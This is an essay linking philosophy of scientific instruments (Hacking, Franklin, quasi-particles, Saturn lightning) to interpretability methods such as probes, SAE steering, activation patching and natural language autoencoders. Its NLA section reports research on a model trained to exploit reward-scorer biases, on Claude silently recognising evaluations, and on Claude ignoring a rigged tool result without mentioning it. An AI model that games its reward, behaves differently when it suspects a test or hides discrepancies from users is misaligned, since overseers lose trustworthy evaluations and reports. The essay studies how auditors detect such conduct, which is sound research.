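Arithmetic with several steps provides a better cross-check. Interventions on each intermediate result worked only in a particular band of layers, and the bands followed the order of the calculation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had invited, points out that vectors from average differences gave the same bands. Because the results agree in detail and calculating an average difference doesn't require a Jacobian, the averaging of Jacobians probably did not produce the bands. However, both methods still assume that a number such as "nine" has a direction.

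### Different networks

As with seeds, the evidence that the same things recur in different networks is stronger for general patterns than for individual units. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found SAE latents covered similar spaces in different language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant through training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed.

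The J-lens has passed some tests of this kind. Anthropic's researchers repeated their main results on two other Claude models, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model trained by a different company. One result was less clear on Qwen. To complete a sentence about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model presumably has to get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. At Claude's middle layers, swapping out the intermediate step (France) changed the answer more than swapping out the answer itself (Paris). The reviewer used this difference to rule out the possibility that the France direction works only because it resembles the Paris direction. On some of the prompts the reviewer tried on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

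*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller model from 2019. If GPT-2 is too simple to hold intermediate results of this kind, the J-lens had nothing to find, and the failure is weak evidence about larger models.

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, but this does not by itself invalidate the argument. Two networks may both have a feature for French cities because both were trained on text about French cities, and a tool that finds it in each is then correct both times. The worry is that a tool may pick up structure in the input text that carries over into the activations regardless of what the network does with the text. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained labels that scored well even for SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, though those latents mostly did not recur.

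### What the methods have in common

The six tests behind Avery's result on DNA all used one purified extract. Methods for reading neural networks often share a collection of texts in the same way. Suppose a researcher gathers texts about France and about other countries, and the ones about France are longer. A probe trained on these texts will rely partly on length, and a direction calculated from average differences will reflect length too. The two directions will resemble each other, and both will seem to work on new texts from the same collection. The researcher can reveal the mistake by adding short texts about France, but not by adding a third method that uses the same collection.

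Shared assumptions can have the same effect. Probes, SAEs, steering and the J-lens all describe a property as a direction. Suppose a network arranges the seven days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for "Monday" will succeed, and an SAE may well have a latent for Monday. The two methods will then agree that Monday has a direction, but neither will show the circle, because neither can return one. Disagreement may be more useful in such a case. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may find different ways to approximate a curved structure with straight lines.

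Language models also write many of the labels. Song and colleagues had one language model describe pairs of matched latents and another rate how similar the descriptions were. The ratings rose with the similarity of the directions, from 1.7 out of 10 for the least similar pairs to 8.3 for the most similar, which is reassuring. But if the describing model tended to label any passage with long sentences "formal writing", it would give the same label to latents that respond to different things, and the rating model would rate those descriptions as similar.

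Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. Another method helps only if it can rule out some of them, as each change in the Brownian motion experiments did.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is a good test of these ideas, because its researchers expected the tool to make mistakes and looked for corroboration. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's dictionary with ordinary prose. One network, the verbalizer, takes in an activation list h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce h again. Training adjusts both to make the average of this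 error small:

‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means a perfect copy.

This error does not depend on whether the description is true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Both start as copies of the model under study, and at first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

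The descriptions still contained many falsehoods. For a text on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, and to trust claims that recur at several neighbouring words. A claim about what the model believes is harder to check than a claim about the text, because anyone can read the text.

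They therefore corroborated their findings with what they call independent methods, though the degree of independence varied. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it began to answer. One prompt mentioned vodka, so the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. They then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

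Searching the training data is the most independent check in the paper, because it uses no activations, directions or verbalizer and could easily have found nothing. But it most directly confirms the diagnosis of faulty data, which an engineer might have guessed from the Russian answers alone. It gives less support to the claim that the model had made an inference about the user's native language.

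In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent in a set contributed to an answer. Latents for "ends with 91" were active from the original problem onwards and contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did. An attribution graph doesn't use the verbalizer, so it is a fair test of whether the verbalizer's explanation was made up. But it uses the same model's activations on the same conversation, and it needs correct labels for the latents.

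The steering experiments were less independent because they used the reconstructor, which is half of the instrument under test. In one, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the outputs. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "penalty" into a direction with a suitable effect, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had described the original activation correctly.

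Another problem is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so its description of an activation may include information from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. Automated auditors with an NLA could discover this behavior without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer was copied from that model after the model had learned about the biases from invented documents. When the verbalizer mentioned the biases, the information might have come from the activation or from this earlier training. Testing a verbalizer copied from a model that was not trained on the documents would help to distinguish the two.

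Similar doubts affect the finding that Claude sometimes recognises a test without saying so. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and in every case the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing less often or about as often as before. We would expect this result if the NLA detects a belief about being tested, but also if it detects wording that sounds like an exam, since the rewriting removes that too.

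The J-lens paper reports that J-lens and NLA readings of such awareness tend to agree. The reviewer thinks this somewhat corroborates both tools, but would expect some correlation anyway, because both rely on how the model's vocabulary is laid out among its activations. The paper also tests whether the J-lens helps auditors, using cases where the accepted answer came partly from NLAs, and the reviewer is not confident that those answers are right. Van Fraassen's suspicion that people adjust one instrument to match another is easier to believe here than in the case of the platelets, because one tool helps to set the standard for the other. The Russian answers would make a better test case, because anyone can read the faulty training examples without using either tool.

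## What does manipulating a thing prove about it?

Hacking based his trust in microscopes partly on agreement and partly on microscopists' ability to interfere with the specimen. They inject fluid into a cell and expect it to change shape, or stain it and expect it to change colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seeing the predicted effect strengthens belief in both the observation and the instrument. It would be strange if an outline produced by a faulty lens swelled just when someone injected fluid into the cell.

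Hacking made a bolder claim about electrons. Physicists at Stanford were looking for fractional electric charges by watching how a superconducting metal sphere moved in a field. They first neutralised any charge already on the sphere by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". His position, entity realism, is that we have good reason to believe in the unobservable things that experimenters use as tools, even if we doubt the theories about them. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, he pointed out that J. J. Thomson began measuring the mass of his "corpuscles" almost as soon as he recognised them in 1897. From the start, physicists interacted with electrons more than they tested for their existence. In Hacking's view, electrons stopped being hypothetical once physicists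 could use them systematically to affect other parts of nature.

Injecting a cell and spraying a sphere use intervention for different purposes. The microscopist knows that the needle delivered fluid and uses the injection to check whether the microscope shows the result. The Stanford physicists used electrons without observing them, relying on the electrons' charge to affect a sphere, and Hacking took the physicists' success to establish that electrons exist. The microscopist's check can mislead us if we are wrong about what the needle did. But a tool can work even if we are wrong about what it is, and this has been the main source of trouble for entity realism.

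### Objections to entity realism

In *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, Resnik (1994) doubted that manipulation could replace explanation. He argued, in a passage that Gelfert (2003) quotes in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, that nobody can rationally claim to be using an entity as a tool without evidence for it. Someone who says that electrons neutralised the sphere needs a reason to think so, and the reason will be that electrons explain what happened.

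Hacking's best defence is that experimenters need some knowledge of electrons but not a full theory. They rely on what he called home truths, such as the electron's charge and mass, which survive changes of theory. They design a device around these truths from the beginning, rather than building it, seeing it work and then inferring that electrons exist. This answers Resnik if his complaint is that manipulation depends on high-level theory. But Hacking thereby concedes that home truths need a source, and that a person who lacks them gains little from spraying electrons.

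Reiner and Pierson (1995), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, argued that Hacking relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Opponents of realism reject this kind of inference when realists apply it to the success of science, so on this view Hacking's argument is as circular as the ones he wanted to replace. Reiner and Pierson also argued that even if something unobservable neutralised the sphere, concluding that it was one kind of thing "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds" requires a further inference.

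In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller (2016) adopts a general view of such inferences that can answer the charge of circularity. When a court infers guilt from fingerprints and a witness, its inference is only as good as its knowledge of how people usually commit crimes. Inferences in physics may likewise rest on background knowledge specific to each case, without a general principle that good explanations are true. This answer wouldn't persuade van Fraassen, but it should satisfy someone who only wants to know whether a particular result is an artifact. It doesn't address the number of kinds.

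Gelfert's own objection is the most damaging, because in his cases the spraying works even though the thing sprayed does not exist. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor. After someone misplaced a contact, their device finally amplified the current, but only with the opposite polarity to the one they had planned. It behaved as though positively charged particles were entering the material, although the only particles free to move there are electrons. The apparent particles were holes, places where an electron is missing and the positive charge of the fixed atoms is left unbalanced. Gelfert compares holes to bubbles in a sea of electrons.

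Physicists use many such quasi-particles. In a ferromagnet at its lowest energy, all the electron spins point the same way. Flipping one spin would lower the total magnetisation by one unit. The total falls by the same amount if all N spins tilt slightly, each reducing it by 1/N of a unit. Physicists call this collective tilt a magnon and treat it as a particle. Experimenters can even put a spin on a current of quasi-particles and inject the current into another material. Hacking had called putting a spin on electrons the clincher for believing that electrons have spin.

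An entity realist could accept that holes are real, but Gelfert objects that "real" would then cover anything that has effects, since no particular set of electrons makes up a given hole and the same electrons support magnons and other quasi-particles at the same time. He does agree that the causal powers are real. A physicist who injects holes is right about what they do to the current, and would be wrong only to claim that they are a second kind of charged particle. Successful manipulation therefore seems to be good evidence of a stable effect but poor evidence about what produces it, including whether the cause is one thing or many acting together.

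### Five versions of the argument

Hacking never set out his argument in full, so it is hard to say whether these objections refute it. Miller finds five possible arguments, each resting on a different kind of warrant.

On one reading of Hacking's argument, experimenters' success would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. This reading supports a strong conclusion, but it is an inference to the best explanation, and Hacking seemed to deny that he was making one. On another reading, experimenters cannot help treating electrons as real and so ought to believe in them. That may describe only their psychology, and it is unclear why everyone else should defer to them. Hacking may instead have meant that laboratory practice would be impossible without electrons. Against this, Miller cites Margaret Morrison's case of physicists who used quarks to study another property, charm, before they were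 convinced that quarks existed.

Miller also compares Hacking with Giambattista Vico, the philosopher who held that we know what we can make. Hacking said that the best evidence that we understand a thing's causal powers is that we can build machines from scratch that exploit them. But engineers often produce an effect reliably without fully understanding it, and they may not know what would happen if the conditions changed. Hacking may also have offered no argument at all. Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to refute the view that matter exists only in the mind, and a visitor to a physics laboratory may come to believe in electrons in much the same way.

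Miller thinks that the first three readings could support one another, but that the last two fit badly with them and with each other. The reading about building machines is the most useful for judging tools, because it requires the experimenter to predict what a manipulation will do and then get that result reliably.

### When any number can be changed

Interventions on a neural network are easier to control than injections into a cell, which wound the cell and may miss their target. A researcher can set exactly the activation she chooses to any value, leave all the others alone, and run the same input again as often as she likes.

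Everyone agrees that a neural network's activations exist. The doubt is about how to describe them, for instance whether a certain direction is the network's feature for France. Changing the model's output by pushing activations along that direction doesn't settle the question, because almost any direction, including a random one, will change what a model writes if a researcher pushes far enough. A description gains support only when it predicts the change that occurs and other descriptions would have predicted something else.

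The distinction between checking an instrument and establishing an entity also applies to neural networks. If a researcher replaces "France" with "Italy" in a text and a probe's reading changes to match, that is a check on the probe, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Hu and colleagues describe a similar difference in human vision. Researchers can decode what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the network's activations.

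Ablation, patching and steering test different things. Suppose a network answers "Paris" if either of two components, A or B, is on. When both are on, ablating A makes no difference, because B still produces the answer, so A is not necessary. If a researcher takes a run in which both are off and patches in the "on" value of A, the network answers "Paris", so A is sufficient. Now suppose the network needs both components. Ablating A removes the answer, so A is necessary, but patching A into a run in which both are off does nothing. Ablation alone would therefore miss A's role in the first network, and this kind of patching alone would miss it in the second. The results also depend on the state of the rest of the network. In the second network, patching A is enough if B is already on.

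Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but the researcher chooses the strength, and the network may never reach that strength by itself. None of the three tests, used once, shows what a component does. For example, cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable only supplies electricity and doesn't determine which tune plays.

### When the rest of the network compensates

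Ablation is harder to interpret if the other components change their output in response. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who ablated attention heads, the components that move information between words. Later components partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work on backup components, which do little until an ablation removes the component they replace.

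Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of "Paris", but when a researcher removes it, a later component adds 2 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. She might conclude that the component hardly matters, although it normally supplies most of the answer. The experiment measured the drop correctly, but the drop depends on how the whole network behaves after the removal.

Ablation can also exaggerate how much a part matters. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song. When researchers destroyed the region permanently, the song suffered for a while and then recovered. The sudden silencing had apparently upset downstream circuits that could work without the region once they adjusted. Ablating part of a neural network is more like the sudden silencing, because the network can't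 adjust unless someone trains it further. Setting an activation to zero may disrupt later layers simply because they don't normally receive a zero there.

### Steering Llama with coffee

Steering with SAE latents has produced some of the most vivid demonstrations in interpretability, and Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce them in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 latents. A language model had already labelled the latents. They steered with a coefficient that sets how hard to push on a latent, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and a negative number suppresses the latent.

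The basic result held up. A layer 18 latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee at a steering coefficient of 2. At −2, it no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop in a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract latents, including one in layer 17 for regret and sadness, which turned cheerful openings into melancholy ones at a coefficient of 10.

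Other latents steered the model less reliably. One in layer 16 was labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms". Without steering, the model gave baseball as its favourite sport. A coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. A latent in layer 15 for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 the output first mentioned a cup of hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. A latent in layer 18 for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon. Steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

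Ronge and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't estimate how common the failures are. They also sampled the model's words at random, though with a fixed seed, so a single continuation is weak evidence about any one coefficient. The soccer answer might have appeared only because a small intervention happened to change which words were sampled. The tea and the robin are harder to dismiss because they recurred at more than one strength.

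In the case in the title, by contrast, intervention helped to correct a mistake, much as injecting a cell can expose a misleading image. A latent in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it at −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. Both the activations and the steering indicate that the latent concerns the letters "coff" rather than coffee.

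Hacking's physicists could design an electron gun because an electron's charge is always the same. Ronge and colleagues found few such dependable facts about SAE latents. They could not predict from a label which steering coefficient would work, or which of five coffee latents in layer 18 would respond best to which coffee words. They conclude that researchers should put less effort into naming latents and more into predicting what manipulating them does, much as regulators approve a drug for its tested effects without fully understanding how it works. Even successful steering gives limited support for a particular SAE's dictionary of latents, since SAEs with random parts have matched trained ones on a test of causal editing.

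Strong steering can also activate parts of the network that are not normally used. Suppose two activations normally lie between 0 and 1, and a later component switches on only when their sum exceeds 5. Ordinary text never switches it on, but adding 10 to one of the activations does. A researcher may then credit the steered direction with an effect that comes from this component. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, acknowledge that their edited activations may fall outside the model's usual range. They think such edits can still be sound, because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and adding a direction to that total is a similar operation. However, in their benchmark of steering methods, edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. We would expect this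 incoherence if the edits pushed activations outside their usual range, but it doesn't prove that they did.

### An illusion in patching

Patching looks safer than steering because the new value comes from a real run of the network. But researchers often patch only one direction within a component, and the combined result may be a state that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead. If a is the activation list in the run under study, b is the list from the other run, and d is a direction of length 1, the patched list is

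a + (b·d − a·d) d

b·d and a·d measure how far each list lies along d. The patch replaces that one value and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged.

The earlier example with two activations, u and v, shows what can go wrong. The activations are (−1, 0) on texts about Italy and (1, 0) on texts about France. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like u, which no later layer uses, disconnected. They call one like v, which stays at 0 on ordinary texts but would produce "Paris" at 1, dormant. Now patch from France into Italy along the diagonal, d = (0.71, 0.71):

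1. The Italian activations lie at −0.71 along d, and the French ones at 0.71.
2. The difference is 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1).
3. The patched activations are (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the network answers "Paris".

Patching u alone would do nothing because no later layer uses it, and patching v alone would do nothing because v is the same in both runs. The diagonal differs between the texts because of u and affects the answer because of v, so it looks like the place where the network stores the country.

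Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2. One task used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and the model had to name Mary as the recipient. An automated search for directions whose patches change the answer found one that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it lay in a layer that, according to earlier circuit work, contributed almost nothing to the task. Such a search is especially exposed to the illusion because it rewards any direction that changes the answer. The researchers also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that did seem to carry the order of the names, and supported this with further experiments on the circuit, so they were not objecting to patching in general.

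### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include developers of the search method, and they reject the word "illusion". They work with a small network that Makelov and colleagues had invented. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

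The output is therefore always x, and the third activation appears to carry the signal. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal of the first two activations. The patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the supposed illusion, since the output changed even though the third activation did not.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that later layers ignore, then patch along the remainder. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third activation itself, the direction (0, 0, 1), which was supposed to be the correct answer. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it reduces the effect from 5 to 1.8. The test therefore rejects the correct direction as well as the misleading one.

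The figure of 1.8, however, depends on how the remainder is scaled. The remainder is shorter than length 1, and Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov's code stretches it to length 1 before patching. The patch then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so the correct direction passes, whereas Wu and colleagues expected the stretching to make the shrinkage worse. The misleading diagonal leaves a remainder that points the same way, so it passes too. In this little network, the test fails both directions or passes both, depending on the scale. That supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the test does not separate good explanations from bad ones, though not quite for the reason they gave.

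Wu and colleagues were also unimpressed by the evidence from GPT-2. They prefer to measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network gives exactly the answer that the proposed explanation predicts. In the suspect layers it was between 0 and 4.2%, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch narrowed the gap between the scores of the two names. That gap can change considerably without changing the answer.

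The remaining dispute is about whether a dormant path belongs to the network's way of working. One can describe the small network as copying x in more than one way, with some copies cancelling out, as in x − x + x. Wu and colleagues would say that finding an extra copy reveals a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, but find it implausible that so many layers of a real model contain pairs of paths that cancel perfectly. Someone who wants to know how the network answers ordinary questions can reasonably leave out a path that no ordinary text activates, but someone who wants to know what an edit might make the network do has to include it. Disqualifying every patch that creates a state no input produces won't help, because patching the third activation also creates one, (1, 0, 5).

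### Finding any algorithm you like

Both sides in this dispute were looking for directions in the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the search isn't limited to directions. In the test they studied, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, then checks whether swapping a variable's value changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, almost any algorithm will pass under fairly mild assumptions.

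Researchers can manipulate a network successfully without learning how it computes its output. Suppose a network reads two digits, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ. At some layer, each of the four possible inputs produces a different list of activations. One researcher claims that the network first works out whether the digits are equal. Another claims that it first flips x and then compares the result with y. Each writes a table that assigns values of her variables to the four lists. To change a variable, she looks up the list with the values she wants and inserts it at that layer, and the later layers produce the right output. Both score 100%, but neither has learned anything about the order of the network's steps, because the tables require only that the four lists differ.

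On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange intervention accuracy from language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. Much of the computation must therefore be in the map. Restricting maps to directions prevents the most extreme cases, but it assumes that networks represent things as directions. Without that assumption, researchers need another way to decide how complicated a map may be, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled one. High accuracy after an intervention is therefore evidence about a network only if researchers limit the map and can justify the limit.

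### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a sound intervention usually shows only that a component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes a behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs. They propose a procedure for getting from relevance to role, and begin by warning that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. In this procedure, she treats her choice of object, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. She then asks whether the network uses the information she has found, what each component does with it, and how the components depend on one another. Finally, she checks what stays the same across training runs and models, and returns to her choice of object if the answer is surprising.

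Several different interventions can reveal more than a single strong one. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, cells on both sides of the motor cortex were active in a pattern that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity departed from the pattern but quickly returned to it. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not return to the pattern before the wait was over. Apparently, either side could keep the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have distinguished this arrangement from one in which each side recovers by itself.

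Suppose that ablating a component stops a language model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The component might carry the name of the country, look up capitals, or raise the score of every place name, and any of these would explain the result. If it carries the country, then patching in its value from a sentence about Italy should also change the answer to "The language of France is". If it only looks up capitals, that answer should stay the same. If it favours place names, ablating it should also weaken the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in", while patching in the Italian value should leave the answer "Paris" unchanged, since the sentences about France and Italy both call for a place name.

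## How can a result be defended when there is only one instrument?

Hacking's two tests need resources that an experimenter may not have. Skaer had a second kind of microscope, and a biologist can inject fluid into a cell, but an astronomer may have only a radio telescope and can't inject anything into a planet. Franklin thought Hacking's answer was correct but incomplete, and he listed seven other strategies that physicists use to defend a result. Most of his examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Slobodan Perovic.

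### Known phenomena and known artifacts

Calibration is the simplest strategy. Before trusting a new type of spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths of light that a substance emits or absorbs, a physicist can try it on hydrogen. Hydrogen emits visible light at 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, the best-known lines of the Balmer series. If the spectrometer shows these lines, she has more reason to believe what it shows about an unfamiliar substance. If it doesn't, she has good reason to doubt all its results. But the check detects only faults that affect these lines, so a spectrometer could pass it and still be inaccurate in the infrared.

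An experimenter can also check that an instrument shows an artifact that should be there. In the 1940s, people measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules could not always prepare a pure sample, and sometimes had to put the substance in an oil paste or a solution. The spectrum of the oil or solvent should then appear on top of the substance's own. Since they already knew the oil's spectrum, finding it in the combined spectrum gave them confidence in the rest. Unlike the hydrogen check, this one takes place during the measurement, so it would catch a spectrometer that had gone wrong since its last calibration, though it would not reveal an unknown contaminant.

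### Lightning on Saturn

The third strategy is to eliminate plausible sources of error and rival explanations. Franklin names it after Sherlock Holmes, who told Watson that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. In Franklin's example, both Voyager spacecraft detected short bursts of radio waves as they flew past Saturn in 1980 and 1981. Scientists ruled out lightning, dust, faults in the data transmission and interactions with Saturn's environment, and so argued that the bursts came from electric discharges in the planet's rings.

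The bursts did come from lightning. Kaiser, Desch and Connerney (1983), in *Saturn's Ionosphere*, describe how researchers began to discover the mistake. The bursts arrived in episodes about 10 hours 10 minutes apart, but Saturn takes 10 hours 39 minutes to rotate. The first analyses placed the source in the rings because an object there could orbit in 10 hours 10 minutes. Other researchers then pointed out that fast winds carry the clouds at Saturn's equator around the planet in about the same time, which made lightning a candidate again. Further work showed that a long storm at the equator could have produced the observed pattern of bursts, but a source in the rings could not.

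Placing the lightning at the equator was also a mistake. *Scientists Solve a 45-Year-Old Mystery of Lightning on Saturn* (Czech Academy of Sciences, 2026) reports that a new analysis places it at 35 degrees north, where Voyager's cameras had recorded storm clouds. They had recorded none at the equator. Saturn's ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of its atmosphere, can bend radio waves over the horizon, so a spacecraft may receive bursts from a storm that is out of sight. Nobody knew about this effect until the Cassini spacecraft orbited Saturn between 2004 and 2017. *Saturn Electrostatic Discharges during the Voyager era* (Imai, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect and the spacecraft's motion made the episodes seem closer together than the storm's rotation would suggest.

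Both wrong answers relied on the assumption that the time between episodes was the time the source took to go around Saturn. Elimination failed here because scientists crossed the true explanation off the list, not because it was missing from the list. The agreement between the two Voyagers was good evidence that the bursts were real, but it could not reveal a mistaken assumption that scientists applied to both sets of data.

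### Patterns and theories

Sometimes the results themselves are too orderly to be an artifact. Galileo's early telescope might well have produced false spots of light near Jupiter. But it is hard to believe that false spots would disappear and reappear as moons do when Jupiter eclipses them, or obey Kepler's third law, which holds that the cube of a moon's distance divided by the square of its period is the same for every moon of a planet. Io orbits at 5.9 times Jupiter's radius in 1.77 days, and Europa at 9.4 times in 3.55 days. The ratio is about 66 for both. (Galileo could not have argued this way in 1610, because Kepler published the law in 1619.)

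Robert Millikan made a similar argument when he measured the charge of the electron with oil drops. He watched the charge on his drops change between 1,000 and 2,000 times, and every change was one fixed amount or a small multiple of it. A leaking or badly adjusted apparatus would probably have given amounts in between.

The fifth strategy also relies on a match, but with a theory that already has independent support. In 1983 two experiments found signs of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The leading theory predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c² (1 GeV/c² is slightly more than the mass of a proton). The experiments measured 81 ± 5 and 80 (+10, −6) GeV/c². The candidate events also had the predicted form, an energetic electron flying off to the side with no jets of other particles. Franklin thinks a background process that imitated the W would have been very unlikely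 to agree with the theory so well.

The more precise the prediction, the less likely a background is to match it by chance. If a background could have produced any apparent mass between 20 and 120 with equal probability, it would have fallen within 5 units of the prediction one time in ten. If the theory had predicted only a mass between 20 and 120, agreement would not have been evidence against a background. The Saturn bursts also matched a prediction, since objects in the rings do orbit in 10 hours 10 minutes, but clouds at the equator circle the planet in the same time.

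In the sixth strategy, the well-supported theory concerns the apparatus. Physicists understand electrons and radio waves well, which gives them some confidence in electron microscopes and radio telescopes. It also lets them calculate an instrument's limits. A radio dish 100 metres across, receiving waves 21 centimetres long, cannot separate two sources closer together than about a quarter of the Moon's width, so an astronomer should distrust any finer detail in its maps. Franklin notes, though, that users of electron microscopes and radio telescopes don't rely on theory alone.

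### How many bumps should chance produce?

The last strategy is statistical. In the 1960s many physicists were looking for new short-lived particles. They calculated the combined mass of the particles that came out of each collision, sorted the collisions into bins by mass, and looked for a bump above a smooth background. Suppose the background should put 100 collisions in one bin. The count will vary by chance, typically by about 10, the square root of 100. This typical variation is the standard deviation, so a count of 130 is three standard deviations above the expected count.

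Chance alone produces a deviation that large in only 0.27% of bins, and physicists informally accepted one as a sign of a new particle. But they were plotting a great many graphs. In 1,000 independent bins, the probability of at least one such deviation is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

When someone pointed out the problem, physicists raised the standard to four standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.0064% per bin. The same calculation then gives

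1 − (1 − 0.000064)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06

These figures count dips as well as bumps. For bumps alone, the chance per bin is half as large, and the two figures fall to about 74% and 3%.

This matters even when the 1,000 bins are divided among many physicists. If fifty groups each examine twenty bins, any one group has only a 5% chance of a false alarm at three standard deviations, but there is still a 93% chance that at least one group will get a false alarm. That group may be the only one to publish, and its readers will not know about the other 980 bins.

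A stricter threshold protects only against chance. Suppose the true background in the bin is 110 events, but the physicists have calculated 100. The excess of 10 is one standard deviation, so nobody will notice it. With a hundred times as much data, the excess is 1,000 events and the standard deviation is 100, so the mistake looks like a discovery at ten standard deviations.

### Do the strategies have a common justification?

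Franklin and Howson (1988), in *It Probably Is a Valid Experimental Result*, defended the strategies with Bayes' rule, the rule used earlier for the two microscopes. Suppose a physicist gives her new spectrometer a probability of 0.6 of working properly. A working spectrometer would show the Balmer series with probability 0.95, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. If the spectrometer passes, the probability that it works rises to

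(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 0.88

If it fails, the probability drops to 0.09. The other strategies work the same way, since each looks for something more probable if the result is correct than if it is not. For example, moons are more likely than specks on a lens to obey Kepler's law.

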